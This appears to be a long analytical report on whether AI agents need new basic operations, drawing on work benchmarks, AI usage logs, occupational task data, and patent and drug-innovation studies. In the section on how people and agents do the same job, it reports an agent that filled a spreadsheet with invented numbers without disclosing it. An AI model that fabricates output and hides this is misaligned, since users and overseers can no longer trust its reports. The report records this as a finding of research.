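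It isn't clear how much agents have improved on the hardest tasks, because Snorkel AI doesn't report results by tier. The two easier tiers add up to 122 tasks, so v1.1 may leave out most of the hardest tier. But one of v1.1's sample tasks, extracting financial data from a company's annual report, was previously in the hardest tier.

### GDPval and repeated attempts

GDPval is OpenAI's dataset of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Mazeika and colleagues say models were already near human parity on its tasks in 2025, and describe the tasks as kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. The most recent results come from GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that uses Elo scores to rank models by how their results compare with each other. Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861, over 100 points more than Fable 5, according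 to the newsletter article *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, the older model would win about 56% of direct comparisons. GPT-6 Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have stopped working too soon. Elo scores compare models but don't measure how many deliverables a client would accept, so unlike an automation rate, they can't provide even a lower bound on coverage.

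Repeated attempts at the same task are better evidence of whether agents have the tools they need. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tested agents on long tasks in professional services. The best agents completed fewer than 25% of the tasks on a single attempt, and up to 40% when they had eight attempts and needed only one success. An agent that succeeded once had sufficient tools on its other attempts too, so any failures on that task must have had another cause, such as a poor plan or a careless mistake.

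### Four causes of failure

Sun and colleagues used AI models to classify the failures of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. They attributed 47% to the agent's approach, either a wrong strategy (30%) or giving up early (17%). Another 31% came from poor understanding, mostly gaps in specialist knowledge (25%), and 22% from errors in carrying out a sound plan. They conclude that specialist knowledge is the main bottleneck, although wrong strategies caused more of the failures they classified.

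The failure categories include problems with graphical interfaces and lack of time, but not missing tools. If an agent failed because it lacked a necessary operation, the failure would probably have been labeled "wrong strategy" or "incomplete", so the categories can't show how rare such cases are.

A classification aimed at the need for new primitives would separate four causes:

- **A missing primitive:** no arrangement of the agent's tools could have completed the task.
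- **A wrong composition:** the tools were sufficient, but the agent left out a step or arranged the steps badly.
- **Poor handling of professional software:** the agent chose a suitable program but couldn't use it well enough.
- **Poor judgement of quality:** the agent could have done better but accepted a bad result.

Neither benchmark sorts its failures this way, so the causes in the table are inferences from short published descriptions. A closer look at the agents' logs could change some of them.

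| Published failure | Benchmark | Likely cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video of eight seconds instead of eight minutes | Remote Labor Index | Wrong composition | The agent could have made more clips and joined them |
| A house that looks different in each picture | Remote Labor Index | Wrong composition | Pictures rendered from a single 3D model would have matched |
| Estimated values in place of simulation results | Agents' Last Exam | Wrong composition | The agent set up the right simulation but didn't reliably extract its results |
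| A fake picture of a redesigned bathroom | Remote Labor Index | Poor handling of software | GPT-5.5 used an image generator, and its actual 3D model was malformed |
| A video of a bird that didn't match the reference picture | Agents' Last Exam | Poor judgement | The agent could use the editing program but accepted the wrong result |
| A robotic voice-over | Remote Labor Index | Poor judgement, or a missing primitive | A freelancer can record a person, while some agents had only a speech generator |
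| Inability to playtest a real-time game | Remote Labor Index | Possibly a missing primitive | An agent that sees one screenshot at a time may react too slowly |

The two possible missing primitives are both effect primitives, since one records sound and the other senses and controls a game quickly enough to play it. This fits the theory section's conclusion about agents with a shell. The agent might still succeed without a new tool, because better voice settings might make the speech sound natural, and some games can run slowly enough for an agent to test them.

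Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, but agents made little use of graphical interfaces and usually wrote scripts instead. Sun and colleagues link this to a lack of specialist knowledge. A script can be a good substitute for professional software if the agent knows what the software would have done. Otherwise, adding a new button or command to the software is unlikely to help.

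A test by the Center for AI Safety gives more direct evidence of poor judgement. The Center built an AI judge that opened each deliverable in the appropriate application and decided whether a client would accept it. After calibration on older models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, whereas people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. An agent with similar judgement would often stop working before the result was good enough. Adding a critic agent to the Center's tests did improve results, even though an AI reviewer probably misses some of the same flaws as the agent it reviews.

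### A redesigned engagement ring

One project in the Remote Labor Index shows how hard it can be to identify a single cause of failure. A client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring, with its rectangular emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise, a narrow shape with a point at each end. The client also wanted photorealistic pictures of the new ring in rose gold and yellow gold. The input was a reference photo and a table of specifications. Fable 5's ring was much better than those made by earlier AI models, but a client would not have accepted it as finished work. The Center for AI Safety called it unprofessional because of the rounded, low-effort design of the prongs that hold the stone.

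A missing primitive is an unlikely explanation. The agent had to model the band, the stone and the prongs, assign the two metals, and render the pictures. Its desktop included Blender, FreeCAD and OpenSCAD, which together can do all of this. The job didn't need a new method either, since jewellers routinely set marquise stones.

Fable 5 could have combined its steps wrongly, but this seems unlikely because it delivered both a model and pictures, so the steps evidently worked in the order it chose. It may have been unable to shape better prongs with the software, or it may have been able to but accepted these as good enough. The gap may also have been in its knowledge of what prongs a marquise stone needs, rather than in its tools.

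A researcher could test these explanations by telling the agent that the prongs look unprofessional and asking it to fix them with the same software. If the agent then produced good prongs, the problem was probably its judgement. If it tried and failed, the researcher could describe the correct shape in detail. If the agent then succeeded, that would suggest it had lacked knowledge, while another failure would suggest it handled the software poorly. There would be good reason to blame the toolset only if a skilled person also failed with the same programs.

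### Low pass rates do not show a need for new primitives

Professionals completed all 240 freelance projects, evidently with ordinary software, so Fable 5's score of 15.8% doesn't show that the other 84% need something that doesn't exist yet. The index accepts files such as Photoshop documents, AutoCAD drawings, spreadsheets and MP4 videos. Mazeika and colleagues also rejected projects in proprietary formats they couldn't display, which makes it even less likely that the freelancers relied on unusual tools.

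This shows that the necessary operations existed, but the agents may not have had them. A freelancer may have used commercial programs, while the agents' desktop relied on free ones such as GIMP and Blender. People can also listen to a recording or watch an animation at full speed, which an agent may have no way to do. An operator could close some of these gaps by giving the agent existing software, which is much easier than inventing a new operation, but an agent limited to its original tools would still fail.

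Agents' Last Exam is less open to this objection because its virtual machines come with the software for each task, and engineers do a trial run of each task before accepting it. Only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit, so lack of time also explains little. When Sun and colleagues ran 12 models in the same harness, the models' overall pass rates ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%. GPT-5.5's pass rate varied less across five harnesses, from 19.1% to 24.0%. These results show that a better model can complete many tasks that a weaker one fails in the same environment. They don't show the effect of removing tools, because every harness had the same kind of access to the desktop.

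Scores on both benchmarks rose considerably within a year, which also suggests that most failures didn't come from missing primitives. If they had, better models would soon have stopped scoring higher unless someone extended their toolsets. Some of the increase on the Remote Labor Index may come from the added applications, but those applications already existed.

### High pass rates would not show that existing primitives are enough

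Even a perfect score on both benchmarks would not show that existing primitives are enough, because their selection rules, like those of the experiments described earlier, remove many tasks that could reveal a missing primitive. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Besides physical work and work that involves talking with the client, the index excludes work that uses live services the client has set up and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Much of this work depends on effect primitives or permissions that a self-contained folder of files can't provide.

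Agents' Last Exam has a similar limitation, although it covers all 55 of its own fields. To define those fields, Sun and colleagues used an AI model to screen US occupations for work that people can do at a computer and that produces a checkable result. Only 117 of the 867 occupations in the government's classification remained. These counts don't show what share of jobs or wages the remaining occupations represent, and many of the excluded occupations also involve some computer work. Even so, a perfect score would not measure how well agents do most kinds of work in the economy.

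Other selection rules lower the scores. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already complete many of those projects. Including them would have raised the initial automation rate. The published rate is therefore not an estimate of the share of all freelance work that agents can do, and it is hard to say whether the true share is higher or lower.

The need for a checkable result also affects how much invention the tasks require. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example they would reject, because there is nothing definite to compare the result with. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game in a particular program, because software can compare the copy's maps, characters and events with the original. The accepted task requires many of the same operations but no original design. A high score on it would be good evidence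 that agents can combine existing methods, but almost no evidence about whether they can find new ones.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents to go along with real usefulness, but they argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole digital professions. In many jobs, someone first has to find out what the client wants, get access to the relevant systems and decide which task to do. In a benchmark project, a person has already done most of that work and put the results in the brief.

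## Logs of human and AI work and occupational task data

Unlike benchmarks, logs record work as people and agents do it. Some cover the clicks and commands in a single job, and others cover the requests that many people send to an AI system. These logs suggest that agents and people break ordinary jobs into much the same steps, and that nearly all requests to AI resemble work that people in some occupation already do. But this resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers sorted the requests using lists of existing work.

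### How people and agents do the same job

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 attempts by people and 64 by agents at the same 16 tasks. The tasks, such as checking attendance records and designing a logo, covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. For each task, Wang, Shao and colleagues hired three professionals through Upwork, let them use any software they liked, and ran four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two different models.

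The recording software saved people's mouse and keyboard actions along with screenshots. The average human recording had 5,831 actions, or 981 after the researchers merged consecutive keystrokes and scrolls. A program then compared successive screenshots and marked a boundary wherever the picture changed sharply, as it does when someone switches from a browser to a code editor. This split the work too finely, since zooming in on a page also changes the picture, so a language model merged neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose, such as widening a column, making a header bold and adding borders to format a spreadsheet. The model also grouped small steps into larger ones, forming a hierarchy from single clicks up to the whole job. The researchers processed the agents' recordings in the same way.

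To compare two workflows, a language model paired up their steps and the researchers corrected the pairs. The match is the share of steps across both workflows that have a partner. For example, if a person's workflow has six steps, an agent's has four, and nine of the ten have a partner, the match is 90%. At the top level, people and agents matched on 83.0% of steps, and the matching steps came in the same order 99.8% of the time. People who worked without AI matched each other on 84.0% of steps, so an agent differed from a person about as much as two people did from each other.

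At a finer level of detail, agents matched only 34.9% of the steps of people who wrote programs and 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't. Agents wrote programs for almost everything, even slides and logos, with a program-use rate of 93.8%, while people more often used software such as Excel and PowerPoint. The agents also used different methods from one another. To design a company's web page, one drew it with a Python image library, another wrote HTML, the third used an image generator and the fourth used a program its developers had built for such work.

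This is the reverse of the pattern in code histories, where short pieces were familiar and long ones were new. The likely reason is that Wang and colleagues labelled steps by purpose, while the code studies compared text. The label "clean the data" covers both manual work in Excel and a ten-line script. A job that follows a familiar plan can therefore be completed with quite different tools and operations.

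The 83.0% figure probably overstates how standardised work is. Everyone received the same instructions, and instructions to clean some data, chart it and prepare slides already include most of the main steps. The researchers also chose skills that seemed feasible to automate. Their result shows that agents follow the usual plan once someone has specified the task, but not that most work has a usual plan.

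The number of actions is an even poorer basis for comparing agents with people. Agents averaged 33.8 actions per attempt, compared with 981 for people, but an agent can type an entire file in one action. A measure of coverage that limits the number of steps would need separate limits for agents and people.

The agents were faster and cheaper than people but much less reliable, with success rates 32.5% to 49.5% lower. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. Those costs exclude checking the agents' work, which it badly needed. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills filled a spreadsheet with plausible numbers without disclosing that it had made them up. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would do better.

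The agent that failed with the bills succeeded with the tools it already had once Wang and colleagues showed it how a person had opened the bills one by one, extracted the data, and combined the results. It didn't need a new primitive, although it had looked as if it couldn't see well enough to do the job. In a data analysis task, the Manus agent couldn't find its way to the right files, and showing it a person's workflow didn't help. Once a person had collected the files, the agent finished correctly, and the two together took 68.7% less time than a person alone. These are only two cases, but they point to a missing plan in the first and a missing input in the second. Scores on benchmarks of paid work can't distinguish between these causes.

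### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index estimates what mix of work people give to AI, which recordings of 16 tasks can't show. It uses samples of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models and matches each one to the closest task in O*NET, the US catalogue of occupations. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) counted more than 3,000 different tasks on Claude.ai, its chat service, in November 2025. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations, including 6% for the top task, modifying software to correct errors.

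Anthropic (2026) found in its next report that the share of the ten most common tasks had fallen to 19% by February 2026. Almost all the tasks in the February sample had already appeared in an earlier one, so the fall is little evidence that people were inventing new uses for Claude. Part of the fall came from programmers moving from the chat service to Claude Code, whose traffic Anthropic counts separately. Coursework also shrank from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because of student holidays, while personal use grew from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up and asked about things like sports results and the weather.

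By contrast, concentration rose in traffic from businesses and developers who connect their own software to Claude. The ten most common tasks made up 28% of this traffic in August 2025 and 33% in February 2026. These percentages measure how evenly use is spread over known tasks, so they can change without anyone doing anything new. For example, if half of all programmers stopped asking Claude to fix bugs, the share of the ten most common tasks would probably fall.

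The January report also introduced "economic primitives", Anthropic's name for measurements it makes by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts of conversations. They include how long a person would need for the task without AI, how much education it takes to understand the request, how much freedom the user gave Claude and whether Claude succeeded. They are not basic operations that an agent can combine to do a job, so adding one to the Index is not evidence about whether work needs new operations.

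Anthropic's June 2026 report added a classification of what people get from their conversations, with more than 30 types of output. In chat and in Cowork, another Anthropic product, 93% of conversations produced one of these outputs. Explanations were the most common (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). In conversations about work, documents and reports were the most common (20%). These formats are all familiar, but an output's format is weak evidence of whether its content is new, since a report may contain last month's sales figures or a new theory of inflation.

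The June report also rated how many decisions users left to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations and translations scored lowest because the request largely determines the answer, while websites, games and presentations scored high because they involve many choices. Ratings averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of that difference came from people leaving more decisions to Claude on the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code.

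Whoever makes these decisions, most of them are presumably about composition, such as what to put on a page and in what order. A high rating means that Claude had many options to choose from, all of which may have been used before.

### Workers doing tasks from other occupations

*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), an OpenAI study of who does each kind of work, analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages from US ChatGPT users in eight occupational groups, including design, engineering, finance and sales. A model matched each message to one O*NET activity, and the researchers then checked whether O*NET associates that activity with the sender's own occupation.

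Chin and Richmond found that 61.5% of messages concerned generic work, such as writing emails, 21.8% concerned the sender's own occupation and 16.8% concerned someone else's. The study's headline figure of 43.5% excludes the generic messages. It is the share of the remaining 38.6% that concerned someone else's occupation. That share ranged from 77% in customer experience and 75% in design to 28% in the lowest group. Chin and Richmond give the example of a marketer who once had to wait for a web developer and can now troubleshoot a website herself.

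The 43.5% figure depends heavily on which messages count as generic. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a nationally representative survey of US workers instead of logs, and they argue that measures based on chat logs tend to classify too many conversations as generic. If a fifth of the generic messages in the OpenAI study should have been assigned to specific occupations, the figure could be anywhere from 33%, if all of them belonged to the sender's own occupation, to 57%, if all of them belonged to other occupations.

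The study mostly shows tasks being redistributed across people, not recombined. The marketer who fixes her website is doing a task that is new to her, but she uses methods that web developers already had. She would be recombining tasks if she joined several of them in one project, for instance by writing an advertisement, building the page it links to and analysing the resulting sales. Chin and Richmond can't tell how often this happens, because they classify single messages and give each one a single main activity.

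The data also don't show what the same workers did before they had AI. People in small firms have always covered for missing specialists, and the data contain a hint of this. Among users with typical message volumes, the share of all messages about other occupations' work was 18.9% in workspaces with two to five seats and 16.3% in those with more than 100. People may also ask ChatGPT more often about work they don't know well, in which case their messages would overstate how much of their working day they spend on such work.

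Some of these borrowed tasks become habits, according to OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026). A Chinese news report, 财联社's *OpenAI最新研究* (2026), gives figures from the study, which followed about 6,200 workers. Tasks from other occupations that a worker had already tried rose from 13.1% of their AI activity in April 2026 to 25.9% in July. Part of this increase is probably automatic, because a worker's list of tasks already tried can only get longer. The monthly gains shrank from 7.4 percentage points to 3.5 and then 1.9, as one would expect if workers had fewer new tasks left to add to their lists.

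A comparison between workers is more convincing. Those who had used AI for a particular task from another occupation in one month had a 23.6% chance of using it for that task the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who hadn't. So some experiments become personal routines, although workers who try such a task usually don't repeat it the next month.

Freelance projects come closer to showing recombination, because one job posting can require several skills. The freelance instalment of OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* series, produced with Upwork and published in November 2026, reports that clients are combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related postings cover a broader mix of work. If these findings are right, they support the view that new demand often combines existing skills in new ways.

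A count of new combinations needs to be compared with the number expected by chance, though. A marketplace with 1,000 skill labels has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible sets of three, so new combinations would keep appearing for years even if clients chose skills at random. A client can also create one by adding "AI" to the description of a project that is otherwise the same as last year's. Because clients write postings in terms of known skills, the postings are unlikely to reveal a need for a skill that doesn't have a name yet.

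### What O*NET can't register

All the logs described so far rely on O*NET in some way, as does much other research on automation. Wang and colleagues count 923 occupations and 18,796 task descriptions in it. O*NET links these tasks to detailed work activities, which it groups into broader intermediate activities. This common list lets researchers connect requests to wages and employment, and compare countries. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work-related use of ChatGPT in nearly 100 countries into 165 intermediate activities.

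The disadvantage is that a classifier limited to an existing list of tasks can't identify work that is missing from the list. Suppose a user asks for help testing whether one AI agent can trick another into revealing a password. The closest entry might be a general one about testing computer security. Choosing that entry would be reasonable, but the record would no longer show what was new about the request. Even if 5% of all messages concerned kinds of work that had never existed before, a study of this design would count none of them as new.

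Chin and Richmond's procedure gives every message an existing label, so new kinds of work don't appear as new in the results. Their model first assigns a message to one intermediate activity, then picks a detailed activity from that group or the five most similar groups. The researchers also removed messages about occupations outside their eight groups, such as healthcare, and some new kinds of work may have been among them. Others may be part of the 43.5%, because if a designer does something unprecedented and the closest label belongs to engineering, the researchers record it as a designer doing engineering work.

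Broad labels group different kinds of work together, even for familiar tasks. The most common marketing task among people outside marketing was developing promotional materials, which accounted for a quarter of their marketing-related messages. This category covered advertisements, flyers, videos, presentations and product sheets. An agent would need several different routines to produce these, and perhaps a video editor.

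The same problem weakens the finding that almost all of Claude's tasks in February had appeared in earlier samples. It doesn't rule out that new kinds of work had emerged. The finding is still somewhat informative, because the roughly 3,000 tasks in the November sample are only about a sixth of O*NET's list. Users could have brought Claude thousands of other listed tasks, but few of those turned up. Many of them involve physical work. Use seems to have settled on the listed tasks that a person can do at a computer.

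Anthropic partly avoids the problem by also grouping requests by similarity, without reference to O*NET. This method produced groups such as AI agent design and research on potential business customers. It can reveal a new kind of work once many people are doing it, but a request that only one person has made will still be placed in the nearest group or be too rare to report. It would help if classifiers had a "none of these" option and researchers published how often it was used.

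### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) looks for new work more directly, by comparing successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles. It finds that most US workers are now in specialties that entered the index after 1940. Since 1980, the new specialties have mostly been in well-paid professional work, with fewer in low-paid services.

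A classifier limited to the 1940 list would have missed all of this. It would have put every web developer in the nearest available category, perhaps with draughtsmen or clerks, and its results would have shown no new kinds of work in the economy. Chin and Richmond write that new forms of work "eventually appear in occupational classifications", so a classification always lags behind the work.

A new job title doesn't necessarily mean a new primitive. A wind turbine technician inspects machinery, tightens bolts and replaces worn parts, as mechanics did in 1940, although the machine is new. An MRI technologist, by contrast, depends on a scanner that can sense things no instrument could sense in 1940, which is a new effect primitive. A social media manager is an intermediate case, because writing and answering customers are old skills but publishing a post requires access to a service that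 somebody first had to build. Firms also create new titles when they split an old job into narrower ones or rename it. Counting titles can therefore overstate the need for new primitives, while a fixed list of tasks hides it.

By 2018, more than half of workers were in job specialties that did not exist in 1940, so the share in the older specialties fell by slightly more than 0.9% a year on average. At that rate, a list of job specialties would stay nearly complete for a year but become badly outdated within a working lifetime. This is only a rough guide to how quickly a list of an AI agent's operations would go out of date, because the data describe jobs and predate AI agents.

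### Tasks that never reach the logs

A missing effect primitive may show up in usage logs only briefly, because people stop asking for what they can't get. If an accountant asks Claude to pay a supplier and finds that it has no access to the bank, she will pay the supplier herself and won't ask next month, so that month's log will contain no sign of the unmet need.

People who give up on AI entirely also disappear from the logs. In Anthropic's February data, conversations by people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to succeed than those by newer users. When the researchers compared similar tasks and users, the gap was three to four points. Experience may have taught these people to use Claude better. But Anthropic notes that its sample doesn't include early users who have since left, who may be the ones whose work Claude couldn't do.

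People's requests also depend on the tools they have. Between August and November 2025, Anthropic added file creation, persistent memory and agent skills to Claude. The company suggests that these changes may have contributed to a shift from handing over whole tasks towards working on them with Claude. If so, the November log partly reflects the new tools and isn't an independent measure of the work people need done.

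A task's absence from the logs doesn't prove that AI lacked a tool for it. Bick and colleagues found that workers use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but that in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it. People with very similar work make different choices, so habit, employers' rules or a lack of interest must explain many of the gaps.

A survey in Anthropic's June report gives some idea of what is missing. About 9,700 Claude users answered it, and Anthropic linked their answers to samples of their use. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and an understanding of context. Others named building trust and managing people. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions concerned management tasks, which suggests that managers mostly use Claude for other things.

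Some of these gaps could come from missing inputs. An agent that doesn't attend meetings or hear corridor conversations will lack context, however good its judgement is. A new sensor or permission might fix that, but probably wouldn't make employees trust the agent. The survey can't separate these explanations. Its respondents are also unusual, in that around 30% work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% are women.

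### Whether valuable work looks less routine

Highly paid work looks somewhat different from other work in the logs, as one would expect if new primitives matter most there. The June report compared work conversations by the typical wage of the occupation that normally does the task. Conversations in the best-paid third used 2.07 times as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third, with 1.53 times as many turns and 1.34 times as much text from Claude per turn. Users also tended to leave more decisions to Claude for types of output that used more tokens.

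People also choose stronger models for better-paid work. In the February data, the share of Claude.ai conversations that used Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, rose by 1.5 percentage points for every $10 increase in hourly wage. In the November data, Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

These findings suggest that well-paid work involves more decisions and is harder to reduce to a fixed workflow, but they are not evidence that it needs new operations or methods. As with the freelance projects, length indicates little about novelty. Differences in the type of output explained about 44% of the relationship between wages and tokens, since building an app takes far more text than explaining a term. The relationship also has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn almost three times as much as statistical assistants ($68 an hour against $24), yet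 conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

Wages are also an imprecise measure of value, because they are averaged across an occupation rather than set for each task. At a marketing manager's $80 an hour, an hour spent choosing a slogan that will earn a company millions counts the same as an hour spent updating the campaign calendar. If the rare, inventive tasks in each occupation are the most valuable, average wages won't show it. To find those tasks, researchers would need prices for individual tasks within an occupation, and an expert's judgement of whether each one required a technique or tool that wasn't already on record.

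Greater variety doesn't indicate greater value either. Between November and February, the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell as a share of use, and the average wage associated with its tasks fell slightly, from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. The added variety came largely from simple questions.

Prices on Upwork offer a more direct test because they are set for individual projects. *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), from the Indian business site Makhana Mornings, gives figures from the OpenAI and Upwork study. AI-related postings with a fixed price had budgets about 52% higher than other fixed-price postings in the same category and month. AI-related postings with an hourly rate offered only 1.5% more, but the hourly contracts that led to paid work involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. The fixed-price and hourly figures come from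 different sets of contracts, so they can't be multiplied together. Still, they suggest that clients with AI-related projects were mostly buying more work and paying little extra per hour. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that these new combinations of skills depend on rare inventions, unless competition between freelancers kept rates down.

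## Evidence from patents, research and AI-made discoveries

Most patented inventions seem to recombine existing technologies, even though patent law requires every invention to be new. Because of that requirement, patents should still contain far more new methods than the everyday requests in usage logs. Inventions with a new component tend to be worth more, but in the few cases researchers have measured, they are too rare to account for most of the value. AI systems have recently devised new methods in mathematics and computer science, which suggests that usage logs contain little invention because people rarely ask for it.

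### Two centuries of US patents

*Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) uses US patents from 1790 to 2010 to compare how often inventors introduce new technologies with how often they combine known ones. The US patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make the invention new. One code, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin in measuring or testing devices. The office has about 161,000 codes and can add one when the existing codes don't describe an invention.

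Youn and colleagues treated each code as a building block and each patent's set of codes as a combination. They found that about 60% of patents had a combination that no earlier patent had, and this share held steady for almost 200 years. The number of codes grew about as fast as the number of patents until around 1870, then slowed sharply. They conclude that new technologies play a minimal role in invention once the system is mature.

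Inventors still have many combinations left to try. The 161,000 codes allow about 13 billion pairs and 700 trillion sets of three. If inventors picked from these at random, they would almost never repeat a combination, so a reuse rate of 40% shows that they mostly stay near what already works. Many of the untried combinations are useless, such as the espresso-making toothbrush that Youn and colleagues give as an example.

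The 60% figure depends on granularity, as the figures from code histories do. A patent that adds one code to a familiar set of five counts as a new combination, and longer sets are more likely to be unique. Many new combinations also join closely related technologies. In about half of recent patents with several codes, all the codes belong to one of the patent office's 474 broad classes, up from about 30% in the decades after the Second World War.

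### What patent codes miss

The patent office creates a code only after it recognises a technology as distinct. Until then, examiners file the technology under the nearest existing codes, which makes it look like a combination. O*NET's fixed list of tasks causes the same problem in usage logs, but the patent office partly corrects it by applying each new code to older patents as well. A code added in 1990 can therefore first appear on a patent from 1975. The office can't do this for technologies it hasn't recognised yet, so the count of new codes is probably too low for the most recent years.

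Relabelling old patents may also exaggerate the slowdown. About 150,000 codes, 93% of the total, had already appeared by the late nineteenth century. This is more likely because many codes describe broad functions than because inventors had found nearly all the building blocks of modern technology before the transistor, plastics or genetic engineering. If a code covered all devices for measuring temperature, its first patent might be for a mercury thermometer, and a later infrared camera would not count as new.

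A patent's codes are a poor guide to the invention's importance. The patent on recombinant DNA, a founding technique of genetic engineering, has 24 codes, but 20 are from the same class, so it looks like a narrow combination of related technologies. So although the slowdown in new codes is reasonable evidence that broad technical functions recur, it is weak evidence that new methods have become rare.

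### New ingredients in allergy drugs

Researchers can use chemistry to measure a drug's novelty without relying on patent examiners. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, used an algorithm to break down 13,786 patented anti-allergy drugs into 1,044 different functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that largely determine how a drug acts in the body. Teng classed a drug as novel if it had a group that no earlier drug in the data had, as a combination if its developer had never used its groups together before, and otherwise as a refinement.

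Between 1990 and 2010, 13% of new drugs were novel, 79% were combinations and 8% were refinements. The novel share fell from 20% to 8% over the period, while firms kept patenting about 650 drugs a year. Some of the combinations were new only to the firm that made them. If only those new to the whole market are counted, the combinations' share falls to 65%.

The 13% could be too high or too low as an estimate of how often these drugs needed something new. A functional group can be new to allergy drugs but already used in other medicines. But a drug made entirely of known groups may have needed a new method of synthesis, which Teng's measure would not count.

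### Where the value of inventions lies

These counts would be misleading if the few inventions with new components were worth far more than the rest. Returns are uneven enough for that to be possible. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top 10% of inventions accounted for between 48% and 93% of total returns, depending on the data set. A survey reported in *The Value of European Patents* estimated the mean value of a patent at more than €3 million, the median at about a tenth of that, and the most common value at a few thousand euros.

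Teng used the stock market's response to drug patents to compare the value of the three types of drug. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, patents on novel drugs were worth 183% more than patents on refinements. The premium was 95% for combinations that used another firm's functional groups and 73% for combinations of a firm's own groups. Among drugs that never reached trials, there was no clear difference in value between the types.

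Based on these figures, novel drugs would make up 13% of the drugs and roughly 19% of the value if all types of drug entered trials equally often and had similar numbers of patents. Combinations would account for about 77% of the value. The premiums are imprecise, and the gap between novel drugs and the better class of combinations could be due to chance. But novel drugs would need a premium several times larger to account for most of the value.

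In *The double-edged sword of recombination in breakthrough innovation*, Kaplan and Vakili (2015) tested whether the most successful patents introduce new ideas or combine distant ones. They studied patents on fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms) and the related carbon nanotubes. They used software to sort the patents' vocabulary into topics and identified 189 patents that introduced a new topic. Those patents received about 1.4 times as many citations from later patents as the average patent did.

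Of the 189 patents that introduced a topic, 20 were among the 109 most-cited patents, the top 5%. They were overrepresented there, making up 18% of the most-cited group but less than a tenth of the whole sample. The other 82% of the most-cited patents developed a topic that already existed.

Unusual combinations had no clear advantage overall. Patents that drew on distant or varied fields tended to receive more citations directly, but they were less likely to introduce a new topic, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. New topics came more often from inventors who searched narrowly within one field. Studies of other patents have had mixed results. According to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), a 2001 study by Fleming found that unfamiliar combinations received fewer citations on average, but their citation counts varied more. *Exploring Novelty Differences between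 Industry and Academia* (2026) found that highly novel patents received more citations than others.

However, citations are a poor measure of a patent's monetary value. In the European survey, citations and three other common indicators together explained only 2.7% of the variation in patent value. In *When creation and capture diverge*, Giacomo Marchesini and Giovanni Valentini compared citations with stock-market reactions for patents owned by listed US companies, and found that the correlation between the two disappeared among the most exceptional inventions. Only 9% of technological breakthroughs were also economic breakthroughs, according to IESE Insight's *Many of the patents companies file are useless*.

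IESE Insight illustrates the difference with two patents. Coca-Cola's patent on a system for carbonating drinks on demand received only four citations in a decade but ranked in the top 1% of its technological class for economic value. It was valuable largely because Coca-Cola already had a brand and a distribution network. A small company called Healthetech patented a wearable health monitor, and later patents, including some from Apple and Garmin, cited it hundreds of times. Healthetech couldn't bring the monitor to market on a large scale and eventually let the patent lapse. The invention may have been worth a great deal to others, but it would have almost no value if measured by what Healthetech earned from it.

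### Growth from combining old ideas

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) presents an economic model in which new ideas come from combining old ones. Each successful combination can itself be combined with other ideas, so each success increases the number of possible combinations.

Suppose there are 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs, and one pair in 100 yields a useful new idea. Testing every pair adds about 50 ideas. These create 6,225 new pairs, which yield about 62 more ideas. If researchers test all the new pairs in every round, they will have about 21,000 ideas after six rounds. But if they can test only 5,000 pairs per round, they will have about 400, however many untested pairs remain.

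Weitzman argues that growth ultimately depends on this second limit, people's ability to turn an abundance of potential ideas into usable ones. In Teng's model of the drug industry, removing recombination cuts growth by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero, because new ingredients become harder to find. Teng fitted the model to a single drug market, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

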